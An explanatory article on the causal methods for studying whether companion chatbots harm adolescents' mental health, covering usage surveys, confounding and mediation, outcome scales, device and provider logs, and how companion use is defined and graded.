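# Matched observational studies of companion chatbots and adolescent mental health, and the confounding that usage logs cannot rule out

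## The question and the causal terms it needs

A companion chatbot is an AI program that someone talks to as a friend, partner, confidant or fictional character. Robb's slide presentation *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* lists the main products built for this: Character.AI, the most popular with teenagers, where users create characters or chat with versions of celebrities and anime figures; Replika, a customisable "friend" or "partner" that remembers past conversations; Nomi, where one user can keep several companions with their own back-stories; and the AI characters that Meta has built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. General-purpose chatbots can also be companions. A fourteen-year-old who tells ChatGPT about her day every night counts as a companion user, while one who opens Character.AI to rehearse for a French oral exam barely counts, if at all.

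Researchers want to know whether using companion chatbots harms adolescents' later mental health. The answer also has legal weight. At least eight US states are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over alleged harm to children (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026), and Oregon has since filed its own suit (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026). Most of the evidence on adolescents is still cross-sectional (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 2026). Researchers measured chatbot use and mental health at the same time, so they cannot tell which came first. A more informative design matches each user with non-users of the same age, sex and family background and compares their wellbeing some months later. Even then, the comparison may not measure harm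 from chatbot use if the two groups differ in other ways that affect wellbeing.

### How many adolescents use them

Published figures run from about one American teenager in eight to nine in ten, and most of the spread comes from the questions.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children, ran three of the surveys. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, showed 1,060 teenagers a definition of AI companions ("digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want") and told them that ChatGPT or Claude counted if they used it that way. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covered much more, including the AI summaries that appear in search results. The newest survey, from October 2026, covers any use of AI in young people's free time; the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*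 (2026) gives its results.

Two other groups asked young people what they used chatbots for. In the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,458 teenagers about uses ranging from schoolwork to emotional support. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a paper in JAMA Pediatrics, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 about mental health advice. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) defines this as advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

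| Survey | Ages and date | What respondents reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robb and Mann | 13–17, spring 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| | | Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| | | Used one daily | 13% |
| | | Used one for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17, autumn 2025 | Used a chatbot for anything | 64% |
| | | For casual conversation | 16% |
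| | | For emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 12–21, November 2025 | Used a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17, March 2026 | Used any AI, search summaries included | 86% |
| | | Used a chatbot | 67% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 9–17, October 2026 | Ever used AI in free time | 65% |
| | Teenagers only | Ever used AI in free time | 77% |

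The 72% is hard to accept as a measure of companion use. A few months later Pew found that only 64% of the same age group used chatbots for any purpose, and companion users cannot outnumber chatbot users. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the eight-point gap, since Pew's margin was 3.3. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* cites the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who thinks some teenagers may have counted any chatbot despite the definition. Answers to a later question in the same survey also suggest this. When Robb and Mann asked teenagers how they used or viewed AI companions, 46% answered "as a tool or program". 33% named something social, with some choosing more than one answer: 18% chose conversation practice, 12% emotional support, 12% role-play, 9% friendship and 8% romance or flirtation.

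When researchers ask about a particular purpose, their estimates are much closer. In both Robb and Mann's survey and Pew's, 12% of respondents reported using chatbots for emotional support. RAND's figure is higher, at 19.2%, but its respondents were as old as 21, and those aged 18 to 21 had 3.65 times the odds of use of those aged 12 to 14, so the share among minors must be lower. Use is also growing, up from 13.1% in a similar RAND survey a year earlier. RAND's question misses a good deal of companion use, because a boy who role-plays with an anime character for three hours a night but never asks for advice would answer no. It also counts use that isn't companionship, such as a girl asking ChatGPT once how to calm down before an exam.

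OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports the highest figure: 90% of students in a survey by The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, had used an AI chatbot. The 5,500 students surveyed came from 21 schools and school districts already enrolled with the charity, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, so they may not resemble American students in general.

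A fair guess from this evidence is that between a tenth and a third of American teenagers have tried companion use. Far fewer make a habit of it. In the March 2026 survey, 37% of young AI users had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, but only 5% did so daily.

### The outcome nobody sees

If a fifteen-year-old girl starts talking to a Replika companion this September, the causal question is whether her wellbeing next September would be different if she had not used the chatbot. Statisticians write Y(1) for her score on a wellbeing scale next September after a year of use, and Y(0) for the score she would have had on the same day after a year without the chatbot. The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0).

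If a fifteen-year-old girl uses the chatbot for a year, a researcher can measure her score at the end of it, Y(1), but never the score she would have had without the chatbot, Y(0). More data about her would not reveal Y(0), because even a log of every message she sent would describe only the year with the chatbot. Her score from before she started is no substitute either, because a fifteen-year-old changes over a year whether or not she uses a chatbot.

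The question must also specify an alternative to using the chatbot. Without it, a teenager might have slept more, seen more of her friends, or spent the same hours on TikTok, and the chatbot's effect could be different in each case. In an observational study, the alternative is in practice whatever similar non-users do with their time.

Researchers therefore give up on the individual girl and work with averages. With E standing for an average over a group, the difference they observe between users and non-users splits into two parts:

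E[Y | users] − E[Y | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

The first term on the right is the average effect on users, which is how much better or worse off they are than they would have been without the chatbot. The term in brackets is the difference there would have been between the two groups even if nobody had used a chatbot.

The same difference in happiness between AI users and non-users could reflect harm, no effect or benefit. In its March 2026 survey, Common Sense Media asked children to rate their happiness from 0 to 10. Daily AI users averaged 7.9 and children who never used AI averaged 8.5. (The figures cover AI of every kind, not companion use specifically, but the arithmetic is the same.) If the daily users would have averaged 8.5 without AI, AI lowered their average by 0.6 points. If they would have averaged 7.9 anyway, AI had no effect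 on their average. If they would have averaged 7.6, AI raised it by 0.3 points. Common Sense Media acknowledges that a single survey cannot distinguish these cases.

The average effect of companion chatbots on their users can differ greatly from the effect they would have on adolescents in general. Suppose that a year of use adds 3 points to the depression score of a socially isolated adolescent and nothing to anyone else's. If 70% of users are isolated, the average effect on users is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points. If only 20% of all adolescents are isolated, giving every adolescent a companion would raise the average score by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points. Matching non-users to users is a way to estimate the 2.1-point effect, because the non-users are chosen to resemble the users. That estimate describes how chatbots have affected the adolescents who use them, but it should not be used to predict what would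 happen if everyone else took them up.

A randomised trial would address the bracketed term directly. If researchers randomly assigned adolescents to spend a year with or without a companion, the two groups would be alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure. But the researchers would be exposing minors, for months, to something they suspect is harmful, with little benefit in return. Robb and Mann repeat Common Sense Media's advice that no one under 18 use AI companions. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, as Robb notes, so a trial there would need access that the company refuses to give. An ethics board seems unlikely to approve heavy use under these conditions, though researchers have run shorter trials with adults. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider literature, finds that randomised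 trials are more common for therapeutic chatbots, which deliver a set course of treatment, while research on companion chatbots is more often qualitative or observational. It concludes that researchers have documented harms such as dependence in some subgroups but have not yet measured them as causal effects across a population.

That leaves observational designs, in which adolescents decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot. Researchers then look for non-users for whom the bracketed term is close to zero.

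### Confounders, mediators and selection

A confounder is a prior cause of both companion use and later wellbeing. Lack of support at home is a plausible one. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* describes a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, in which those whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that professional help was possible, were two to three times more likely to have used generative AI for their mental health. An adolescent whose parents brush off a request for help will probably be doing worse a year later with or without a chatbot. If a study compares users with non-users without accounting for this, its estimate of the chatbot's effect will include some of the effect of the parents' response. Loneliness that precedes use is the most troublesome confounder.

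A mediator is a variable that chatbot use changes and that in turn changes wellbeing. Nagata and colleagues describe one candidate, the displacement of real-world relationships. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* examines the same path in young adults. Suppose a boy talks to his companion chatbot every evening, sees less of his friends as a result, and becomes depressed because he sees them less. The lost time with friends is then part of the harm. A researcher who matched him with a non-user who also saw less of friends that year would remove the effect the study was meant to detect.

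To estimate the total effect of use, researchers should match on confounders but not on mediators. The same questionnaire item can measure either, depending on when a teenager answers it. "How often do you see your friends?" measures a possible confounder if he answers before first using the app, and a possible mediator if he answers six months after.

Selection bias comes from how people get into the data. Imagine a study that recruits adolescents in the waiting room of a mental health clinic. Some are there because they are depressed; others are there because a parent found out about the chatbot and took fright. Among the adolescents in that room nearly all the non-users are depressed, while some of the users are fairly well, so chatbot use will look harmless or even protective when it may be neither. Matching on age and sex inside the waiting room does nothing about this. (Economists often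 say "selection bias" when they mean confounding, which causes some confusion when the two literatures meet.)

### What the outcome scales measure

"Wellbeing" covers several things, and studies of chatbots mostly measure three: depressive symptoms, loneliness and life satisfaction.

Studies often measure depressive symptoms with the PHQ-9, which also has a version for adolescents. Its nine questions ask about the past two weeks and cover low mood, loss of interest, sleep, appetite, tiredness, feelings of failure, concentration, restlessness or slowness, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. Clinicians usually treat 10 or more as a reason to look further, but the score measures symptoms and is not a diagnosis. Two of the questions concern sleep and tiredness, so a teenager who stays up until two with a chatbot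 can gain several points without being any sadder. Whether that counts as harm to mental health is a matter of judgement, and checking which answers changed can inform it.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* defines loneliness as a perceived gap between the social connection someone wants and the connection they have, so the number of friends an adolescent has does not settle whether they are lonely. The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures this perception with 20 questions. A widely used short form has three, covering how often the person lacks companionship, feels left out, and feels isolated from others. An adolescent who regards a Replika character as company may truthfully report no lack of companionship, and researchers would then have to decide whether the chatbot has relieved the loneliness or only changed how the adolescent understands the question.

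Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgment of their life. On the Satisfaction With Life Scale, respondents rate their agreement with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 to 7, for a total of 5 to 35. Other surveys use a single question answered from 0 to 10, much like Common Sense Media's happiness item. A single question is quicker to answer but gives a noisier measure. High scores are good on the Satisfaction With Life Scale but bad on the other two scales.

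To compare results across scales, researchers often divide a difference by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores in the sample. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a one-point gap between users and non-users is 0.2 standard deviations. A one-point increase is too small to notice in any one adolescent, but across a population it would move a fair number of adolescents over the threshold of 10.

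## What usage logs record about adolescents

Researchers can ask teenagers how lonely or depressed they are, but self-reports are a poor measure of how much they use an app. Kollins, Flannery and colleagues, in *Technology Effects and Child Health*, cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies in which self-reported and measured social media use correlated at only 0.35, which means self-reports explained about 12% of the variation in measured use. Teenagers may be no better at estimating their time with a chatbot, and some won't want to admit to a romance with one. Usage logs record chatbot activity automatically, so they don't depend on memory or honesty.

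### Provider logs and device logs

A provider log is the record a chatbot company keeps on its own servers. Character.AI receives each message and generates the reply, so it can store both, along with the time, on any device where the user signs in, including a school laptop. But the log covers only the company's own product. If a boy moves from Character.AI to a rival such as PolyBuzz, Character.AI's log shows only that he stopped using it. The company also has no records of adolescents who never opened an account, so it cannot supply the non-users for a matched comparison.

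A device log comes from software on the adolescent's phone, and its contents depend on the phone and on what the family will accept. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a large American study that follows children as they grow up, collects phone data for three weeks at a time. According to the ABCD Study's *Novel Technologies*, its Android data give the time spent in each category of app and the number of keystrokes in each app. App makers choose the categories, so a companion chatbot might be under "entertainment" or "social". The study's current iPhone data cover only keystrokes and when the screen was on, and the researchers stopped collecting iPhone keystrokes in October 2022 because the extra keyboard was a burden on participants. Still, the ABCD data include adolescents whether or not they use chatbots.

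| | Provider log | Device log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who keeps it | The chatbot company | Software on the phone, such as a parental monitoring app |
| What the user types | Yes | Only if the software records text |
| The chatbot's replies | Yes | Usually not |
| Use in a browser or on another device | Yes, if the user signs in to the same account | Often not |
| Other chatbots and other apps | No | Yes |
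| Adolescents who never use the chatbot | No | Yes, if they have the software |
| Personal characteristics | Whatever the user enters at sign-up | Whatever the family or researcher provides |

### Minutes of use

The most detailed published device data on adolescents and chatbots come from Aura, an American company that sells parents software for monitoring their children's phones. If the family turns the feature on, Aura puts its own keyboard on the child's phone and records what the child types and in which app. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) used these data to measure how many children use generative AI apps and for how long. ChatGPT was the only app whose use they could also detect from the phone's internet traffic.

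The data run from September 2024 to April 2025. Of the 8,218 children with keyboard data, the researchers kept the 6,488 with at least 14 days of it, including 10 school days. These children were aged 4 to 17, and 2,072 (31.9%) had used a generative AI app. The share rose from 9.4% at ages 8 and 9 to 50.4% at ages 15 to 17.

Most users used the apps very little. Median use was 0.18 minutes (11 seconds) a day, or about 25 minutes over the 141 days of data that the average child contributed. The mean was 2.37 minutes a day, thirteen times the median, because a few children used the apps heavily. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day.

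For a study of harm, this skew matters more than the 31.9%. Comparing all users with all non-users would mostly mean comparing children who open these apps for a few seconds a day with children who never open them. If the heaviest 2% of users each gained 5 points on a depression scale and nobody else changed, the average among users would rise by only 0.1 points. Researchers therefore need to grade users by how much they use the apps, and logs are a natural source for that data.

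For every app except ChatGPT, the researchers relied on typing to measure minutes of use, so a girl who types one line and then spends ten minutes reading the chatbot's story may register as a very light user.

Few children in the sample used dedicated companion apps. Of the 17 apps with at least ten users, seven are marketed for companionship, led by PolyBuzz with 172 users and Character.AI with 128. The seven apps had 423 users in total, but some children probably used more than one, so between 2.7% and 6.5% of the sample used at least one. Surveys suggest that a much larger share of teenagers, between a tenth and a third, have tried using chatbots as companions. The sample includes young children, which lowers the figure, and the figure leaves out children who confide only in ChatGPT.

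Maheux and colleagues did not measure wellbeing, so their data cannot show whether heavy users were doing worse. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports that Maheux has called for research that follows young people over time to find out whether vulnerable ones seek out AI or whether AI use adds to later problems.

### What adolescents type

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, published by Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues in July 2026, analyzes the messages themselves. It covers everything that 3,363 Aura users typed into 88 generative AI apps between January and September 2025, divided into 42,355 user-app-days. A user-app-day is everything one person types into one app on one day, so a girl who uses ChatGPT and Character.AI on Tuesday and ChatGPT again on Wednesday contributes three.

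The researchers used a large language model to label each day of a user's activity on an app with one or more of 11 themes. They tested it on 360 records that two people had labelled by hand and then agreed on. The model scored 0.81 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses a theme or reports one that isn't there. That is accurate enough to describe thousands of users together, but it leaves a fair number of errors in the labels for individuals.

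| Theme | Share of user-app-days | Share of users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using AI as a tool, such as for homework | 62.2% | 83.1% |
| Violence, including in fiction | 15.3% | 20.9% |
| Sexual role-play | 15.1% | 16.2% |
| General role-play | 8.8% | 18.5% |
| Romantic role-play | 8.4% | 14.8% |
| Chatting as with a friend | 6.2% | 25.3% |
| Only a greeting, or nothing of substance | 5.5% | 33.4% |
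| Requests for sexual information or images | 3.2% | 15.7% |
| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 3.1% | 12.4% |
| Practice for real social situations | 3.0% | 15.4% |
| Support for anger or frustration | 1.5% | 8.2% |

A quarter of users, 852 in all, chatted with an app as a friend at some point. Most did not do it often, and the group averaged three such user-app-days each. The 544 users who engaged in sexual role-play averaged twelve. Sexual role-play was more common among younger users, appearing in 11% to 19% of user-app-days among those under 12. At ages 16 and 17, 80% of user-app-days involved using AI as a tool.

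An app's name is a poor indicator of companion use. More than 450 of the 852 users who chatted with an app as a friend did so on ChatGPT, as did more than 250 of the 417 who sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness. A device log that records only which apps are open would not distinguish these ChatGPT users from those who use it for homework.

Aura also records only what the child types, not what the chatbot replies. If a child's messages turn violent, Maheux and colleagues cannot tell whether the child or the chatbot steered the story that way. They think AI companies can probably already see such patterns in their own user data. Both Aura analyses also leave out voice conversations, chatbots in web browsers, and chatbots inside social apps, such as Meta's AI characters on Instagram. A teenager whose only companion is one of those characters would look like a non-user.

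The lack of personal information is a more basic problem for a matched comparison. The only personal characteristic Aura routinely collected was year of birth, which was missing for 227 of the 3,363 users whose messages the researchers analysed. It is also wrong for some users, including eight listed as one year old, presumably because a parent mistyped the date or someone else was using the device. Because the data don't include sex, family income or parents' education, researchers could use them to match users with non-users only on age.

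Aura employs five of the eight researchers who conducted the study of minutes and six of the nine who conducted the study of messages, and some of them hold equity in the company. Aura sells monitoring software, so it stands to gain when parents worry about chatbots. The adoption figures are probably sound, since the 50.4% found at ages 15 to 17 is close to the 51% of 13- to 18-year-olds that Maheux and colleagues cite from a nationally representative survey. The definitions of the themes depended more on the researchers' judgement. For example, the violence theme includes punching and slapping in role-play, so a tavern brawl in a fantasy story counts as violence.

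### When the log is blank

Adolescents could turn Aura's keyboard on or off at any time. If a user has no recorded chatbot activity on a given day, they either did not use a chatbot or used one without the Aura keyboard. Maheux and colleagues cannot distinguish the two, so they rejected the usual statistical methods for filling in missing data. They also suspect that adolescents are more likely to switch the keyboard off for explicit or risky conversations.

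If this is right, missing data could hide the harm researchers are looking for. Suppose a study follows 1,000 adolescents for a year. At the end, the 700 non-users have an average depression score of 5, the 200 light users 5.5, and the 100 heavy users 9. If every heavy user switches the keyboard off, 800 adolescents appear in the log as "non-users", with an average score of (700 × 5 + 100 × 9) / 800 = 5.5. The 200 light users also average 5.5, so companion use looks harmless.

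That is an extreme case, and researchers can partly rule it out. If an adolescent typed text messages through the Aura keyboard on a given day, the keyboard was running for at least part of that day, so a lack of chatbot typing is better evidence that she did not use a chatbot. It still isn't proof, because she could have switched keyboards for one app or used a laptop. A provider's logs cover use of its own product on any keyboard or device, but not what users do after they leave. When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, researchers could not have learned from its logs which of them stopped using companion chatbots and which switched to another company's.

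### Could message text stand in for prior loneliness?

With no loneliness questionnaire in Aura's commercial data, researchers cannot match directly on prior loneliness. They do have a lot of messages, though, so it is tempting to estimate loneliness from the text. The argument would go like this:

1. Lonely adolescents write differently from others, and sometimes they write that they are lonely.
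2. Software can pick up the difference well enough to estimate how lonely someone is.
3. A user's earliest messages to a chatbot show how lonely they were before they started using it.
4. Researchers can therefore match users with non-users on loneliness estimated from text, just as they would on a questionnaire score.

Lonely people plausibly write differently, though the closest evidence here is about depression. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* describes a study in which people with more depressive symptoms used fewer words about social life and belonging in their text messages. It is less clear whether software could estimate loneliness from chatbot messages. On a typical user-app-day in Aura's data, a user sent six messages of about seven words each, and only one user in eight ever sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness. Role-play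 makes loneliness harder to estimate, because a cheerful user playing a lonely character may write far more about loneliness than a lonely user who wants help with chemistry.

Usage logs also start too late to measure an adolescent's loneliness before chatbot use, and the chatbot's replies may influence every message after the first. Suppose a companion encourages a boy to dwell on his isolation and he becomes lonelier in his first week. If researchers treat his messages from the second week as a sign of prior loneliness, they will match him with a lonelier non-user and underestimate the harm. Using only the first message would reduce this risk, but that message is often just a greeting, which is too little to judge how lonely he was.

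Even perfect text analysis would not make the last step work, because non-users have no chatbot messages. Suppose the text reveals exactly which users were lonely beforehand, and 60% were. A year later the lonely users average 10 on a depression scale and the other users average 5, so users as a whole average 8. Non-users average 6. Assume that loneliness is the only confounder. There are at least two ways to explain the gap of 2 points:

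| | Share of non-users who are lonely | Average score, lonely non-users | Average score, other non-users | Average score, all non-users | Effect of the chatbot on users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No harm | 20% | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Harm | 60% | 8 | 3 | 6 | +2 |

The users' messages are identical in both cases. To tell which case is true, the researcher needs to know how many non-users are lonely, which chatbot messages don't record.

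Someone defending the argument could propose using adolescents' messages to friends instead of their chatbot messages. Adolescents write to friends before they ever open a companion app, and whether or not they go on to use one, so this proposal addresses the problems of both timing and coverage. Collecting such data is feasible. In *Neural correlates of depression-related smartphone language use in adolescents*, researchers used software that captured everything adolescents typed on their phones and the app they typed it in, both for those with depression and for a comparison group. Earlier device data without any text, such as how often someone messages friends, would also cover both adolescents who later use a companion app and those who don't.

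Accuracy is then the main obstacle. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* cites one study in which certain signs of depression appeared only in texts to close contacts, and other studies in which people's language varied between platforms. Lonely adolescents may have few close contacts to text, so the software would have the least evidence about those it is most important to identify.

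Moderate errors in measuring loneliness can leave most of the bias in place after matching. In the table's case where the chatbot does no harm, 60% of users and 20% of non-users are lonely, and users score 2 points worse than non-users before matching. Suppose software reading their earlier messages to friends correctly classifies 80% of lonely adolescents and 80% of the others. After matching on the software's classification, users still score about 1.5 points worse, so matching has removed only about a quarter of the bias. The difference remains because half of the non-users classified as lonely are not lonely, compared with one in seven of the users.

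The log must also start before companion use does, which is hard because half of 15- to 17-year-olds have already used a generative AI app. Earlier messages could still be useful in an existing dataset that has no better measure of loneliness. But researchers who recruit new families and ask them to install a keyboard that records everything their child types could easily ask the child a few questions about loneliness as well.

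### TECHWISE

TECHWISE, a study run by Aura, combines monitoring software with questionnaires. In 2025, Kollins and colleagues described a plan to recruit up to 1,000 Americans aged 8 to 17, each with a caregiver, and follow them for three months with Aura's software on their phones. At enrolment, the young people complete the full UCLA Loneliness Scale and measures of depression, distress and wellbeing. Caregivers report family income, their own education and the child's history of mental health diagnoses. The young people repeat the loneliness scale and several of the other measures every month, and rate their mood, stress and sleep from 0 to 100 every day.

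*Nighttime smartphone use and changes in mental health and wellbeing* describes an earlier study that linked device logs to questionnaires in this way. Researchers logged the phone use of 815 young adults during sleep hours and measured their loneliness, depressive symptoms, stress and life satisfaction at baseline and four months later. Those who used their phones at night had slightly more stress and depressive symptoms at baseline but not at follow-up, so the baseline data alone would have been more worrying.

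TECHWISE could run into the same problem, because its first planned analysis is also cross-sectional. Kollins and colleagues intend to predict baseline scores for loneliness, depression and wellbeing from phone use in the first two weeks of the study, including the proportion of time spent on social AI apps. If young people who spend more time on those apps are lonelier, loneliness could explain the chatbot use at least as well as chatbot use could explain the loneliness. A better analysis of the same data would start with young people who were not using a companion at baseline. It would match those who later started with those who didn't, on loneliness as well as age, sex and family background, and compare the two groups at three months.

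There may be too few companion users for that. If TECHWISE participants use dedicated companion apps at the rate in Aura's commercial data, a sample of 1,000 would contain 27 to 65 users, many of whom would have started before they enrolled. Counting companion use on ChatGPT would raise that number. Recruitment has also been slower than the target implies. The study had enrolled 106 young people by May 2025 and, according to Aura's *Kids and AI* (2025), more than 300 by that September. Installing the software might also change the young people's behavior, because parents can use it to set limits. All four researchers who wrote the protocol work for Aura, and they state that no independent researchers were involved in developing or running the study.

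According to the protocol, first findings were due in spring 2026. As of early December 2026 no peer-reviewed results appear to be out, and in July Maheux and colleagues were still describing the data as available "soon". Aura has instead published company reports that draw on TECHWISE, none of which tests whether companion use affects later wellbeing. In the best-known figure from these reports, Aura reports that children send an average of 163 words per message to AI companion apps, compared with 12 in a text to a friend. But in the study of Aura users' messages, which included companion apps, messages averaged about 9 words and the longest was 124. The two analyses can hardly be counting the same thing, perhaps because the company treated a whole conversation as one message.

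Aura (2026) has also used TECHWISE to build a Digital Wellbeing Score, which rates a child's phone habits from 0 to 100 according to how closely they resemble those of young people who reported stress, poor sleep or low mood. Aura states that the score is "not a mental health tool", and it would be unsuitable as the outcome in a study of companion chatbots. *A Summer Online* (Aura, 2026) reports that late-night phone use is one of the strongest markers of a low score, so a teenager who talks to a companion at midnight may score worse regardless of how she feels.

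## Defining companion use and grading exposure to it

Even with a perfect usage log, researchers have to decide which adolescents count as companion users. They can decide by product (whether a companion app is on the phone), by amount (minutes, days or messages), or by function (whether the adolescent turns to a chatbot for emotional support, romance, friendship or role-play). In the table below, "by amount" means at least 30 minutes a day with any chatbot.

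| Adolescent | By product | By amount | By function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confides in ChatGPT for ten minutes every night | Non-user | Non-user | User |
| Does homework with ChatGPT for an hour a day | Non-user | User | Non-user |
| Spends an hour a day getting Character.AI to draft chapters of a novel | User | User | Non-user |
| Plays a knight opposite a Character.AI wizard for an hour a day | User | User | User, if role-play counts |
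| Asked ChatGPT once whether to text a boy | Non-user | Non-user | User, if once is enough |
| Installed Replika and opened it once | User | Non-user | Non-user |

### Product, amount or function

The easiest way to define companion use is by product. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of the interfaces of companion apps, covers only apps marketed as companions, though it notes that people also use ChatGPT this way. That definition suits a study of app design, but not a study of users. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to AI for social purposes. When asked to name their AI companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT and only 19.7% a dedicated companion app. If adolescents are similar, defining companion use by product would put about three-quarters of companion users in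 the comparison group.

Amount has a different problem, which is that an hour of chemistry and an hour of romance look the same in minutes.

Defining companion use by what people use a chatbot for comes closest to what researchers want to know. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* uses wording that would adapt well to adolescents. It counted respondents as users if, in the past three months, they had used a chatbot for company, to share everyday experiences, to express emotions or to seek the kind of reassurance a person might give. It counted them as non-users if they had never used AI or used it only to look things up or to help with writing.

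The drawback is that someone has to judge what each conversation is for. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts by teenagers and parents, sorts use into four modes: emotional support and personal advice, role-play, friendship, and romantic or sexual interaction. This scheme puts a single question about whether to text a boy in the same mode as years of using Character.AI to cope with loneliness. Role-play is even harder to judge because the same activity can be both a hobby and a sign of isolation. One teenager in the study used Character.AI only "because I have no friends to roleplay".

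A workable rule is to classify use by who the adolescent is talking to. Telling the chatbot to write a chapter of a story is tool use, but speaking as a knight to a wizard played by the chatbot is role-play, which counts as companion use. Researchers should record role-play separately so that they can repeat the analysis without it.

It is also better to define exposure by what adolescents do than by how the chatbot feels to them. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a survey by Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 reported that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs or a health condition requiring professional help. If that feeling defined exposure, vulnerable children would be overrepresented among "users" even if every child used chatbots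 in the same way.

### Three measures in the same people

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured companion use in three ways in one sample, so their results show how much the findings depend on the definition. They surveyed 1,131 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters.

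Participants first chose their main purpose from a short list that included entertainment, productivity and social use. They then described their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, which GPT-4o, a language model, classified by whether they indicated companionship. Finally, 237 participants donated chat histories containing 4,664 conversations. One language model summarised each conversation and GPT-4o classified the summary. The outcome was the average of six questions about life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

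The table's last three columns give regression coefficients for wellbeing, where a negative number means lower wellbeing. The final column shows how the association between companionship and wellbeing changed as use became more intense.

| Measure of companion use | Share who qualified | Companionship | Intensity of use | Change with intensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated main purpose | 11.8% of 1,131 | −0.48 | +0.27 | −0.31 |
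| Own description | 51.0% of 1,131 | −0.32 | +0.29 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Donated chats | 92.9% of 237 had at least one companion-like conversation | −0.27 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.13 (not significant) |

The first two shares come from the same people. Of those who chose some other main purpose, 46.8% still described the chatbot in companion terms. They make up about 467 of the roughly 577 people who used such terms. A researcher who relied on stated purpose would therefore put about four in five self-described companion users in the comparison group.

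The 92.9% has a different denominator and a much lower threshold. Donors shared about 20 conversations each, and one companion-like conversation was enough to qualify. If the software wrongly labelled 5% of ordinary conversations as companion-like, 64% of people with 20 ordinary conversations would qualify by mistake (1 − 0.95²⁰). The donated chats do seem to have been very social, since 80.3% were labelled as involving emotional or social support, but some of those labels are doubtful. In one example from the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a user asks a "wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy in an ongoing conflict. This reads like a fantasy quest, though a timid person might well use it to practise courage.

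Companion use was associated with lower wellbeing on all three measures of use. The third coefficient isn't directly comparable with the other two, because the model used the share of each donor's conversations that were companion-like rather than a yes-or-no variable. The coefficient for stated purpose is 50% larger than the one for the descriptions. If stated purpose were just a worse measure of what the descriptions capture, its coefficient should be only about a third as large as theirs, because its comparison group contains so many companion users. Stated purpose probably identifies a different group, people who use chatbots mainly for companionship and who may be more deeply involved or may have been unhappier to begin with.

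Only two of the intensity scale's seven items concern behaviour: time per day and the number of chatbots the person feels able to confide in. The others are attitudes, such as being proud to tell people about using chatbots, and people who are doing well may find that easier. The positive coefficients for intensity therefore do not mean that more minutes go with higher wellbeing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that companion use has a stronger negative association with wellbeing when it is more intense. When companion use is defined by stated purpose, their coefficients support this, but only because wellbeing rose with intensity among people with other purposes, by 0.30 for each standard deviation. Among those who put companionship first, the slope was 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, so intense companion users were no worse off than casual ones.

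The result was clearer for willingness to disclose personal matters. Among people who put companionship first, wellbeing was about 0.30 lower for each standard deviation increase in disclosure, though the pattern was not significant when the researchers used people's own descriptions. The content of conversations may therefore matter more than their length, but people in distress also have more to disclose, which could also explain the pattern.

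The study is cross-sectional and includes only Character.AI users, so it has no non-users for comparison. When the researchers included the size of people's offline social networks and left out intensity, the coefficient for stated purpose shrank from −0.48 to −0.22. Because they made both changes at once, it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to including network size.

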